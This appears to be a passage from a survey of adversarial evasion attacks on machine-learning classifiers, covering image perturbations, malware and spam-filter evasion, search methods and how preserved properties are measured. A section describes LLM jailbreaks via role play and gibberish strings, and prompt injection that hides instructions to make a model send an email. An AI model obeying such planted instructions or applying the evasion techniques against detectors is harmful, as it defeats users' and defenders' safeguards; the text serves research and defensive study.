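The estimate of 727 is rough because all three human judges belonged to the research team and the photographs are tiny. It also comes only from attacks on a heavily defended model. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such attacks mislead people more often than attacks on undefended models do, so the share of invalid pictures may be much lower for those models.

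Some researchers now include the true label in their definitions of adversarial changes. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines adversarial changes to exclude any that alter the true label. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) separates attacks that preserve the true label from those that change it, and notes that the standard error rate counts both. These definitions work well in theory, where the researcher knows the true labelling rule, but in practice someone still has to determine what the altered picture shows.

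Another response is to learn a distance from human judgements. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses a measure called LPIPS, which feeds both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal activity. LPIPS matches human judgements of similarity fairly well, but it is itself a trained model that an attacker can fool. *E-LPIPS* (2019) constructed pairs of images that look different but have a small LPIPS distance, and pairs that look almost identical but have a large one. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that changes too small to alter human opinion often reversed a measure's ranking of which of two images was closer to a third.

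### Running tests on both objects

A natural way to test an object that does something, such as a program, is to run the original and the changed version and compare the results. Pierazzi and colleagues call two objects equivalent, relative to a chosen set of tests, if they give matching results on every test in the set.

They define it relative to a set of tests because program equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine, for every pair of programs, whether the two always behave the same way. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish on that input.

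A perfect equivalence checker can't exist. Suppose one did. For any program M and input w, we could write two short programs. Program A runs M on w, ignores the result and then prints 1. Program B just prints 1. A and B do the same thing if M finishes on w, but if M runs for ever, A never prints anything. Checking whether A and B are equivalent would therefore show whether M finishes on w, which Turing proved no program can do for every M and w.

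Researchers can still prove that particular pairs of programs are equivalent, but for most altered programs they have to test a sample of inputs, which can miss faults. A program that reads a single 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. If a change breaks the program on 1% of them, 100 random tests will all miss the fault about 37% of the time. If the change breaks it on only one input, the tests will almost certainly miss it.

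The tests also cover only the behaviour that their designer thought to check. Two programs can print the same output while taking different steps. The difference may not matter to the program's user, but it matters to an attacker whose opponent monitors those steps. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore allow the set of tests to check a program's internal steps as well as its output. Malware researchers commonly run such tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment.

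### Changes that are safe by construction

An attacker can avoid much of this testing by using only changes that can't affect what the program does, such as adding an instruction that does nothing. If each change preserves the program's behaviour, any sequence of them does too.

This gives the strongest guarantee of function, but it rules out many useful changes, so a failed attack of this kind is weak evidence about what a less cautious attacker could do. The additions may also be easy to remove. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier attack on Android malware detectors that only added entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares the app's permissions, among other things. The app kept working, but a defender could find permissions that the app never used and discard them before running the model. Another attack left traces that simple checks could detect without machine learning.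 A third changed apps more freely and may have altered what they did, which could explain why so many of them failed.

Repeating a harmless change many times can also destroy the property that must be preserved. Adding a word to the toy spam message never removes the mortgage offer, but a reader who has to get through 500 irrelevant words may never reach it.

### Asking people

When the property concerns what people see or understand, the most direct test is to ask them. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no distance limit. Attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, and the model had to name the right one or abstain. To stop models from abstaining every time, the rules required them to answer correctly on at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures. An attack succeeded only if every human judge agreed that the picture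 clearly showed one of the two, and the model confidently chose the other.

Requiring every human checker to agree on what a picture shows protects the defender from trick pictures, such as a bicycle shaped like a bird. It also rejects some attacks that would work outside a contest, where an attacker may need only nine people in ten to recognise the picture. Because human checking is slow, Brown and colleagues planned to accept at most ten attacks a day from each team.

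The answer depends on the question. "What does this show?" tests whether the content survived, while "Has someone altered this?" tests plausibility. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, include both in a definition with three conditions. People must give the altered image the same label as the original, the model must give a different label, and the average rating of how altered the image looks must be within a small tolerance Δ of the average for real images:

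|E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ,

where R is a person's rating and E is the average. The comparison with real images is important because people sometimes suspect those too, especially in older datasets full of poor lighting and low-resolution pictures.

Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks that change an image's colours or use an image generator to modify it. Across 346 participants, none met the standard for going unnoticed. GPT-4o consistently flagged the altered images from only four of the attacks, so it might be useful for a first check but can't replace people. Noticeable changes are a problem for an attacker who has to get past an inspector, but not for the boxing pirate, whose viewers don't mind seeing them.

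Fazlija and colleagues screened out colour-blind participants, who would miss many of the changes, and checked that the others understood the task and were paying attention. They found that earlier studies had typically left out one or more safeguards of this sort. Even a careful study measures people under particular conditions, and someone who glances at a picture on a phone will notice less than a participant paid to look for alterations.

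### Success rate and preservation rate

Suppose a detector catches 100 malicious samples and an attacker then alters all of them. If 90 of the altered samples get past the detector, the attack success rate is 90%. If 60% of those 90 also pass the property test, the preservation rate is 60%, and the number of valid attacks is

100 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 54.

The other 36 evaded the detector but lost the property that had to be preserved. An attack that changes the samples less, and gets only 70 past the detector, produces 63 valid attacks if 90% of those keep the property. It would look much worse if attacks were ranked by success rate alone.

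The calculation works only if the preservation rate is measured on just the samples that evaded the detector. Suppose a paper reports instead that 64 of all 100 altered samples passed the property test. Multiplying 0.90 by 0.64 gives an estimate of about 58 valid attacks, but the real number could be as low as 54, if all ten samples that failed to evade the detector passed the property test, or as high as 64, if none of them did. The lower end is plausible because heavier changes may be more likely both to evade the detector and to break the sample.

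The count of successful attacks is also only as reliable as the property test. If a tenth of the 54 samples that passed the test have actually lost the property, only about 49 attacks succeeded.

*ADVEDM* (2025) shows how much the two kinds of rate can differ. It studied vision-language models of the kind that can guide cars and robot arms. The aim was to make a model miss one object in a picture, or detect one that wasn't there, without affecting its recognition of anything else. The table compares three earlier attacks with two new ones, with results averaged over several models. In the driving tests, which used two datasets, an attack counted as a success only if the model produced a usable but wrong decision.

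| Attack | Success in describing photographs | Preservation | Success in driving tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (earlier) | 73.9% | 19.2% | 17.3% and 19.5% |
| MF-it (earlier) | 83.1% | 14.8% | 16.5% and 17.3% |
| MF-ii (earlier) | 85.2% | 11.3% | 14.8% and 14.3% |
| ADVEDM-R (removes an object) | 76.8% | 66.7% | 74.5% and 80.8% |
| ADVEDM-A (adds an object) | 70.2% | 71.6% | 71.5% and 76.3% |

Two of the earlier attacks, MF-it and MF-ii, have the highest success rates on photographs, but all three earlier attacks do badly in the driving tests. In one example, an earlier attack made a model describe a road as a plate of fruit with a cat nearby. The model then output a refusal instead of a driving decision, so the attacker had no control over the car.

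Preservation here measures the target model's output, which is an unusual use of the term. A language model lists the objects in the target's description of the original picture and checks how many reappear in the target's description of the altered one. If the first description mentions five objects and the second keeps four of them, the rate is 80%. The pictures themselves barely changed, so a person would still have seen the road. Of the four parts, these attacks fell short on the desired output, which was a description wrong about one object and right about the others.

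Multiplying the first two columns would also be a mistake, because the success rate is a share of pictures and the preservation rate is a share of objects. The driving tests are more informative because they check directly for the result the attacker wants.

### When nothing in the input has to survive

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. The attacker usually doesn't care what the input looks like, which makes this an unconstrained attack in Gilmer and colleagues' scheme. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older image problems, and that another decade of research may not produce meaningful progress.

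They also argue that an attack's success is hard to measure because "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers first searched replies for particular phrases and now more often ask another language model to judge them. Many of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it's harmless. An attacker may also be able to fool the judge. A defence that filters replies in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful replies the judge misses.

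They also argue that attacks on language models have no meaningful limits. With an image classifier, the right answer depends on the picture, and replacing a cat with a dog isn't an interesting attack. Researchers therefore needed a rule to ensure that the altered picture still showed a cat, and they used a distance limit as a rough one. With jailbreaks, the developer wants the model never to produce harmful content, whatever the input. Attackers can use role play, long conversations or strings of gibberish, and some studies let them retrain the model. This makes it hard to compare attacks or to say which inputs should count. For example, asking a model to repeat a harmful passage the user has just typed reveals no new weakness.

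The best reply is in the paper's own discussion of alternative views. Distance limits were always a simplification, and researchers could invent similar limits for language models, such as allowing the attacker to add only a prefix of fixed length. They have mostly chosen not to, because real attackers face no such limit. On this view, the field looks less orderly because researchers have finally taken up the problem that Gilmer and colleagues accused them of avoiding.

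This answers the complaint about limits well. An attacker who has nothing to preserve needs no property test, so a distance limit would only make the experiment less realistic. The answer doesn't help with measuring success, which becomes more important once the output is the only thing left to check. How hard success is to measure depends on the attacker's goal. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read, often to make it take a specific action such as sending an email. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can measure success directly in such cases, by checking whether the model sent the email.

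## Searching for an input that satisfies all four parts

In the toy example, the spammer added harmless words until the filter let the message through. Most attackers have a harder search because they have to change a real object, while the model's output depends only on numbers computed from that object. Even if an attacker finds numbers that would fool the model, there may be no way to change the object to produce them.

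### From objects to numbers and back

Pierazzi and colleagues call the set of real objects, such as emails, photographs and programs, the problem space. The feature space is the set of number lists that the model works with. A feature mapping φ converts an object z into one of these lists, x = φ(z). Earlier sections used x for the sample itself, because the difference didn't matter there. An attacker who has worked out an evasive list still has to find an object that φ converts into it, which is called the inverse feature-mapping problem.

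Suppose a filter records how often a message contains "cheap", how often it contains "mortgage", and how many words it has in total. "Cheap mortgage today" becomes (1, 1, 3). So does "Today mortgage cheap", so the list doesn't determine the message. Other lists match no message. A message with the features (1, 1, 1) would have to contain two different words but be one word long, and one with (1, 0.4, 3) would have to contain "mortgage" 0.4 times. An attack that lets the features take any values can easily produce either list.

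This problem mostly doesn't arise with photographs. An attacker can set each pixel to any whole number from 0 to 255 without affecting the others, and the result is still a picture. A neural network computes many further features from the pixels. Those features rarely determine a unique picture, but each step of the calculation has a gradient, so the attacker can follow the gradients back to the pixels.

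Words and programs are harder to search. A word such as "mortgage" can't be changed by a tiny amount, and deleting one instruction can stop a program from working. In software, φ usually has neither an inverse nor a gradient, so the attacker has to change the program, recompute its features and check the result.

### The full problem

Pierazzi and colleagues write the attacker's task in terms of real objects. The attacker has a set 𝒯 of available changes, such as adding a word. They choose a sequence of these changes, T, which turns z into T(z), and try to

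minimise f_t(φ(T(z)))

subject to three conditions:

1. z and T(z) give matching results on every test of preserved function.
2. T(z) passes every check of plausibility.
3. A(T(z)) = T(z) for every preprocessing step A.

Here f_t is the objective from earlier, which is below zero when the classifier gives the desired output. The starting sample is z, and conditions 1 and 2 describe the preserved property. The set 𝒯 (what the attacker can do) and condition 3 (what the system does before its model runs) go beyond the four parts.

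Preprocessing includes compressing an image or deleting code that never runs. Suppose the toy filter counts every repetition of a word, and the spammer gets through by writing one harmless word four times. If the mail service starts deleting repeated words before scoring the message, the score rises from 0.9 to 2.1 and the filter blocks it. Pierazzi and colleagues cite an attack on models that identify programmers from their code. The attack's designers deliberately ignored layout, such as tabs and spaces, because it is so easy to change.

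Condition 3 is stricter than an attacker needs. Saving a photograph as a JPEG nearly always changes some pixels, so hardly any altered photograph would satisfy the condition literally. The attacker only needs the processed version to get the desired output and keep the property.

### Side-effect features

Meeting these conditions often forces the attacker to make changes they didn't want. Suppose they want to add a request to the operating system that harmless software often makes. The request needs valid arguments, and the program has to import the library that handles it. Each addition can alter other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unintended changes side-effect features and write them as η. If the attacker wants a feature change δ, the model receives x + δ + η.

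The spammer in the toy example planned to lower the score from 2.5 to 0.9 with four harmless words. To make them read naturally, the spammer might need a sentence that also contains "offer", which has a weight of 0.5. The score would then be 1.4, and the filter would block the message. An extra word with a weight of −0.2 would instead bring the score down to 0.7. Side effects can lower or raise the score because the attacker chose them to make the object work, not to lower the score.

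They also vary between objects. One program may already import a library that another lacks, so the same insertion changes the two programs' features differently. This is why attackers usually can't calculate η in advance.

### When an attack exists

The conditions on real objects limit how their features can change. Pierazzi and colleagues call these limits Ω. For example, if an attacker can only add things to a file, no feature that counts the file's contents can decrease. Ω is usually looser than the original conditions, because nobody can express a requirement like natural-sounding prose as a rule about features. Two theorems connect attacks on features with attacks on objects.

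An evasive object can exist only if some feature change δ within Ω gives f_t(x + δ) < 0. This condition is necessary because if a valid sequence T produces an evasive object, the feature change φ(T(z)) − x evades the model and lies within Ω. For the same reason, no real object can achieve a lower f_t than the best feature change within Ω.

Researchers can therefore rule out attacks by studying numbers alone, but only if Ω allows everything that a valid change could produce. Suppose they let Ω allow at most three added words in the toy spammer example. No feature change within that limit works, since three words leave the score at 1.3, but a real attack with four words exists. A search that finds nothing also doesn't prove that no attack exists, because it may have missed one.

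The sufficient condition also requires the attacker to know, for every δ within Ω, a valid sequence T such that φ(T(z)) = x + δ exactly. They can then find an evasive δ numerically and apply the matching T, with no side effects. The proof builds T one feature at a time. If the attacker can always set a single feature to any permitted value without changing the others, they can set each feature in turn to the value they want. Pixels under a distance limit meet this requirement, but most programs don't.

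An attack doesn't need this much control, because the attacker only has to reach one evasive list. Pierazzi and colleagues add a more practical version, in which the attacker searches only over features they can set exactly. For the toy spammer, those would be the harmless words, up to the number a reader will tolerate.

### Following the gradient

When the features are numbers that the attacker can adjust, gradient descent is an obvious way to search. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) minimises the classifier's score while keeping the sample within a distance d_max of the original. At each step, the attack calculates the gradient and moves the sample a little in the direction that lowers the score. If this takes the sample beyond d_max, the attack moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. The search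 ends when the score has almost stopped falling.

They tested this on detectors of malicious PDF files, whose features were counts of about 100 structural keywords. Removing content could corrupt a file, so they only allowed the counts to rise. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Such a classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so the attack kept adding the most helpful keyword until its count reached a cap, then moved on to the next. An attacker who trained a surrogate on just 100 files did nearly as well as one who knew the real model.

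Neural networks seemed much harder to evade, but mainly because the search got stuck. Far from the decision boundary their scores were almost flat, so the gradient gave no useful direction. Biggio and colleagues then changed the objective to

g(x) − λ × (density of legitimate samples near x),

where g is the classifier's score and λ sets the weight of the new term. This "mimicry" term pulls the sample towards known legitimate files even where g is flat, and it made the networks much easier to evade. As with defensive distillation, the low success rate had reflected a weakness in the search.

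Mimicry can also damage the preserved property. In a test on handwritten digits, plain gradient descent made a classifier label a 3 as a 7 while the image looked only faintly like a 7. Adding the mimicry term made the final image look like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. Severi and Oprea (2021), in *CY 7790, Lecture 5*, observe that modern attacks don't use the term, possibly because today's datasets are larger and more evenly spread.

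When features change only in whole steps, an attacker can still use the gradient by picking the permitted change that best matches its direction. Turning features back into a real object was easy in these experiments, because an attacker can readily produce a file with the required counts. Biggio and colleagues warn that this is much harder with features such as n-grams, which are short overlapping sequences. They suggest altering the real object at every step so that it stays as close as possible to the gradient's path.

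### Finding a cheap evasion with queries

An attacker who can't calculate gradients can submit inputs and learn from the classifier's outputs. Lowd and Meek studied how easily such an attacker could evade a linear classifier that returns only labels. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks, one that it passes, and a function that measures how far a message departs from the ideal one.

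If features can take any value and each has a fixed cost per unit, the lowest-cost evasion changes only one feature. Suppose the score has to fall by 1.3. Feature A lowers it by 1.0 per unit at a cost of 1, and feature B lowers it by 1.5 per unit at a cost of 3. Using A alone costs 1.3, using B alone costs 2.6, and any mix costs more than A alone. The attacker compares features by changing each one separately until the label flips. Lowd and Meek prove that this method gets within any chosen percentage of the lowest cost, and that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

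Words are harder, since a message either contains a word or doesn't. Even working out whether a given word can ever affect the filter's answer is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a polynomial-time method that handles every case. But the attacker doesn't need to understand the whole filter. If every changed word costs the same, they can always find an evasion with at most twice the minimum number of changes. They treat the legitimate message as a heavily altered version of the spam and repeat two steps:

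1. Undo any change if the filter still passes the message without it.
2. Replace any two changes with one new change if the filter still passes the result.

Suppose the toy spammer's legitimate message consists of six harmless words. It differs from "cheap mortgage" by two deletions and six additions. Restoring both deleted words gives a score of 0.1, and removing two harmless words raises it to 0.9. Removing a third would raise it to 1.3, which is too high, so undoing one change at a time stops at four added words. The spammer can then remove two of those words and delete "mortgage" instead, which gives a score of 0.2. Removing the last two harmless words leaves only "cheap", which scores 1.0 and is one change away from "cheap mortgage".

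The procedure can't stop with more than twice the minimum number of changes. If it did, the best message would get past the filter with fewer than half as many changes. At least one of those changes would then lower the score more than two of the current changes do together, and the attacker would already have swapped those two for it.

In the toy case, the cheapest evasion is again the one that ruins the advertisement.

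Lowd and Meek tested an optimised version on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other a maximum-entropy filter, which is also linear but learns its weights differently. The table shows medians for two lists of words that the attacker could add or remove.

| Attacker's word list | Filter | Words changed | Cost relative to the minimum | Queries |
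|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most frequent words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 most frequent words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |

No successful run cost more than 1.5 times the minimum. However, the medians exclude 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum-entropy runs, in which the attacker never found a single word that flipped the label. Lowd and Meek think a real spammer could usually start again with a different pair of messages.

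Each query means sending an email to a test account, so even 10,000 queries is a lot. Lowd and Meek chose an algorithm that was simple to analyse, and say that knowledge of the domain can greatly reduce the number of queries. They also assume that the attacker can submit any list of features, which they call an idealisation. This assumption leaves out the inverse feature-mapping problem.

### Evolutionary search and learned generators

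An evolutionary search works directly on real objects. The attacker makes many randomly altered copies of the sample, discards those that fail the property test, and keeps the ones with the lowest f_t. The attacker then alters and combines these to make the next generation. This requires scores but no gradient or inverse of φ. The search can waste queries by returning to the same candidates. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes a toolkit for attacks on text, reports that storing the model's earlier answers made one such attack five times faster.

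When a search tries many candidates, most of its successes can be broken programs even if the property test rejects 95% of broken programs. Suppose 900 of 1,000 altered programs no longer work. After the test, 45 of those remain, along with the 100 working ones. If 80% of the remaining broken programs evade the detector but only 5% of the working ones do, the search returns 41 successes, 36 of which are broken.

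An attacker can train a generator, a model that proposes good changes, and reuse it on many samples instead of starting each search afresh. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained an agent to choose from a fixed set of changes to program files. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) treats reinforcement learning as one of the main families of attack on malware detectors, alongside gradient methods. Its remaining group includes generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce samples that a second network can't tell apart from the kind being imitated.

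A generator doesn't automatically preserve the required property. MalGAN, for example, only adds features, because removing one could stop the malware from working.

### Stating the problem and building a solver

TextAttack also divides an attack into four components, but they are different from the four parts used here.

| TextAttack component | What it does | Nearest part of the formulation |
|---|---|---|
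| Goal function | Decides whether the model's output counts as a success | Desired output |
| Constraints | Reject texts that differ from the original in the wrong ways | Preserved property |
| Transformation | Generates possible changes, such as synonyms | None, though it resembles the set 𝒯 |
| Search method | Decides which changes to try | None |

TextAttack's list omits the model and the starting sample because the user supplies them separately. The four parts don't include a search method because they define a successful attack, and a spammer who finds a working message by luck has still succeeded. TextAttack's list includes one because its components make up a program that looks for successful attacks.

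Separating the components makes attacks easier to compare and reuse. Half of the 16 published attacks that Morris and colleagues rebuilt use the same greedy search, which ranks words by importance and changes them in that order. Only one uses gradients to choose its word swaps. A researcher can also adapt an attack on a classifier for use against a translation system by replacing its goal function.

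*Searching for a Search Method* (2020) defines the search space as all the texts that the transformations can produce and the constraints allow. If an attack fails, the space may contain no evasive text, or the search may have missed one. Search methods can only be compared fairly on the same space, since looser constraints make a method look better by letting more texts count as successes.

### Searching a graph of changes

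The same idea applies beyond text. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) represents the possible changes to a sample as a graph. Each node is a version of the sample, and each edge is a permitted change with a weight. Evasion then means finding the lowest-weight path to a node that the model misclassifies.

Trying every path is impractical. With four options at each step, there are about 10^18 sequences of 30 changes, and checking a billion a second would take 36 years. Kulynych and colleagues instead use A*, a standard search algorithm that adds the length of the path so far to a lower bound on the length remaining and explores the node with the lowest total first. They get the bound by measuring the distance to the decision boundary as though every feature could vary freely, since the real path can't be shorter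 than that.

A similar bound works for the toy spammer. If the spammer can only add words and no word lowers the score by more than 0.4, lowering it by 1.3 takes at least four words (1.3 / 0.4 = 3.25). The four-word message therefore makes the smallest possible change under those rules. The guarantee covers only changes included in the graph, and a smaller one could have been left out.

*URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an IBM toolkit that applies this kind of search to many types of input. The user specifies the permitted changes and any constraints, and chooses how the toolkit scores and explores the results. Eykholt and colleagues tested it on mortgage applications, domain names and program files.

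For the mortgage applications, the search could change up to two of seven attributes, including loan duration, age, gender and race. A search that tried every change at each step and kept the best few flipped all the decisions of three classifiers, 92% of those of a fourth and 58% of those of a fifth. The altered applications contained only valid entries, but an applicant can't change their age to get a loan. Much of the experiment therefore isn't evasion in the sense used here, though it does show that the decisions depend on these attributes. URET guarantees only that the output satisfies the user's definition of a valid input, so the user still has to define the preserved property correctly.

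The domain-name experiment gives some evidence about the inverse feature-mapping problem. Some malware generates long lists of domain names to find the server that controls it, and the classifier is meant to recognise these names. URET could change up to three characters in a name. In one version it changed names to fool the classifier directly, while in the other a gradient attack first calculated features that would evade the classifier, and URET then searched for a name with features close to those.

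| How URET chose changes | Success when aiming at the classifier | Success when aiming at the features |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 23% | 27% |
| By trying every change | 85% | 56% |
| From a table of average effects | 45% | 50% |
| With a trained model | 70% | 43% |
| By simulated annealing | 62% | 26% |

Simulated annealing makes random changes and accepts some bad ones early on. The three methods that did best in the first version, against the classifier, all did much worse in the second, which aimed at the features. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that some of the target lists had no matching domain name. That is plausible, but the second version also limited how far each feature could change, which could account for part of the drop. Trying every change took 0.4 seconds per name in the first version and 23 seconds in the second.

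In the program-file experiment, URET produced 38 altered files from 93 malware samples. A large group of antivirus scanners detected an average of 58% of the altered files, compared with 82% of the originals.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers have concentrated on sophisticated algorithms, while real attackers need only simple tricks. Several of the paper's authors work in industry, and some of their evidence comes from commercial systems.

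Researchers looked at screenshots that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain in July 2022. After going through about 4,600, they had 100 that might have been deliberate evasions. The phishers had restyled the impersonated company's name in 25 cases, blurred its logo in 23 and cropped images in 20, none of which requires computing a gradient. Some pages used several of these tricks.

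However, the sample would miss an attack that minimised f_t by a wide margin, because the detector would be confident that the page was harmless and the page would never appear among the uncertain cases. Apruzzese and colleagues also say they can't be certain how anyone made a given page. They think guesswork is the much more likely explanation because it takes little effort and it works.

A 2021 contest challenged entrants to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but evaded seven detectors. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning pair used the fewest queries but took 42 days and relied on expert knowledge of web pages, while the person who came third finished in 12 days. The pair had planned to copy the detectors but dropped the idea when they saw how few queries the leader had used. Because the rules rewarded low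 query counts, the contest is weak evidence of what attackers would do without that incentive. It does show that an attack with few queries can take a great deal of human work.

Researchers have also paid little attention to the systems that criminals attack most. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% reported experiments on images and only 5% covered malware, phishing or network intrusion.

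*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says that gradient attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors, because outsiders can't see the model's gradients and the features constrain one another. But it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there are no real cases, and offers no new evidence.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradient-guided attack on Magika, the model Gmail uses to identify an attachment's type and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published the model, so the researchers had full access to it. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of malware samples. With Google's permission, the researchers also got some malware past Gmail's other checks and through the entire system. Google has since deployed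 a defence.

The 90% figure covers only Magika's answer. Nasr and colleagues confirmed that the malware still worked in the files from the full demonstration, but they did not confirm this for every file type, so the preservation rate is unknown. The attackers here were researchers, and they agree that there are very few known cases of criminals using gradients. They suggest that a criminal could run much the same search by trying random changes.

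The four-part formulation still holds despite the objection because it doesn't require the attacker to use gradients. A phisher who blurs a logo has a model to evade, a page to start from, a desired output of "harmless", and a property to preserve, which is that victims still recognise the brand. Blurring the logo by hand and calculating a gradient are two ways of searching for a solution to the same problem. Kulynych and colleagues make a similar point about their graph, which stays the same whatever the attacker knows about the model.

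The objection is more serious for experiments that treat a single classifier as the whole target. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook fights spam with four layers of defence, which look for automated behaviour, illegitimate accounts, abnormal activity and, finally, forbidden content. Most research attacks only the content classifier. A spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and the same post may get different responses on different occasions. For the formulation to apply here, f has to stand for all four layers, and the spammer can't rely on a single response to learn what f does.

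## Spam and phishing filters: the message still reaches its reader

A spammer starts with a message that sells something and wants the filter to label it "not spam". The property that must be preserved is that people can still read the message and respond. This requirement is loose, because readers of an advertisement may put up with odd spelling or a block of irrelevant text as long as they can still see what is on offer and how to buy it.

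How much oddity the spammer can afford depends on how many responses it costs. If the spammer sends N messages, a share p gets past the filter, and a share r of the delivered messages draws a response, then

responses = N × p × r.

Suppose a spammer sends a million messages, of which a fraction p = 2% get through, and a fraction r = 0.1% of those delivered draw a response. The spammer gets 20 responses. Adding a paragraph of unrelated words might raise p to 50% but make the message look strange enough to halve r, which gives 250 responses. With p 25 times higher, the spammer gets more responses as long as r falls by less than a factor of 25.

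A phishing email tries to trick people into giving up a password or money, so the reader has to believe the message as well as understand it. Oddities that do an advertisement little harm can therefore make a reader distrust a phishing email. Nearly all the experiments below measure p and make assumptions about r.

### Finding the words that work

In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham, an early champion of naive Bayes filters, argued that spammers would struggle to beat them by adding innocent words. The most useful words, such as the names of a person's friends or terms from their work, differ for each recipient, and he thought spammers could not discover them. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) recalls this argument and describes two attacks on POPFile, a naive Bayes filter, that he had presented in 2004.

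One attack added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. A second attack also added random words, but included a remote image in each message so that the sender could see which ones had been delivered. Graham-Cumming trained a second filter on this feedback to learn which words had helped. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he found a small set of words that could get spam through. Turning off remote images removes the feedback and stops the attack.

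Spammers could therefore find the words, contrary to Graham's claim, though he was right that the words were personal. Those that worked on Graham-Cumming's mail included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", which would be of little use against anyone else's filter. In a mailing-list discussion of the result, *spam classification breaker* (2004), Graham-Cumming added that words from a person's public web pages also worked, though less well. He blamed the filters' naivety, because they count a good word in a message's favour wherever it appears.

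Another contributor to *spam classification breaker* described spam disguised as a reply to something the recipient had posted publicly. It would get past the filter and the recipient would open it, but it would make a poor sales pitch. In the terms used above, p is high and r is low.

Other early results depended on the filter. Graham-Cumming reports that Wittel and Wu got spam past SpamBayes in 2004 by adding 50 common English words, but failed against another filter, CRM-114. Critics objected that their test emails had very little header information, which most real filters use heavily.

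### A game with costs

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game in which both sides weigh costs and benefits. Changing feature i from x_i to x_i′ costs the spammer W_i(x_i, x_i′), and getting a blocked message through is worth ΔU. If s(x_i) is the amount a feature adds to the score and gap(x) is the amount by which the score exceeds the threshold, the spammer tries to

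minimise Σ W_i(x_i, x_i′)

subject to Σ [s(x_i) − s(x_i′)] ≥ gap(x).

The spammer makes the changes only if they cost less than ΔU. In the toy example, the gap is 1.3 and each harmless word lowers the score by 0.4, so the spammer needs to add four words. If each word costs 1, the total cost is 4. A spammer who gains 20 from a delivered message will add the words, but one who gains only 3 won't. Dalvi and colleagues point out that a spammer won't alter an email so much that it stops helping to sell the product.

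The test used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer gained 20 points for a successful evasion and lost 1 point for each word added or replaced. In another version, the penalty was based on characters instead of words. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through.

| What the spammer could do | Ordinary naive Bayes filter | Filter designed to expect the attack |
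|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not applicable |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter caught 387 messages before the attack. Adding words got all of them through, and replacing words with synonyms got 314 (81%) through. The experiment assumed, without testing the messages on readers, that extra words do no harm and that any synonym listed in WordNet, a database of English words, keeps the meaning. "Cheap" can mean inexpensive or shoddy, so the synonyms probably made the offer sound worse in some of the 314 messages.

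For each incoming message, the improved filter computes which spam messages a cost-minimising spammer could have turned into this one, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. The toy message with four harmless words could have been produced this way, because removing any of the four would get it blocked. With a fifth harmless word, the spammer could remove one and still get through. A cost-minimising spammer would therefore never have sent this version, so the filter counts no extra evidence against it.

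Lowd and Meek raise a broader form of this objection. The method assumes that the attacker knows everything about the original filter and responds to it optimally, but does not know that anyone has adjusted it.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides play repeatedly, and the game never settled. Words that the spammer overused became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. After the next round of training, those words no longer counted as signs of spam, and the spammer used them again.

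### Good words in bulk

Lowd and Meek called adding innocent words to spam a good word attack, and measured how many words the attack needs against filters trained on real Hotmail messages. The table shows the number needed to get half of the blocked spam through when the filters are set to block 10% of legitimate mail. For attacks that took words from collections of ordinary English, the table gives the result for the best collection.

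| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum-entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Doesn't work | Doesn't work |
| Most common words in ordinary English | 898 words | 845 words |
| Words much more common in ordinary English than in spam | 112 words | 149 words |
| The first good words found by testing the filter | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
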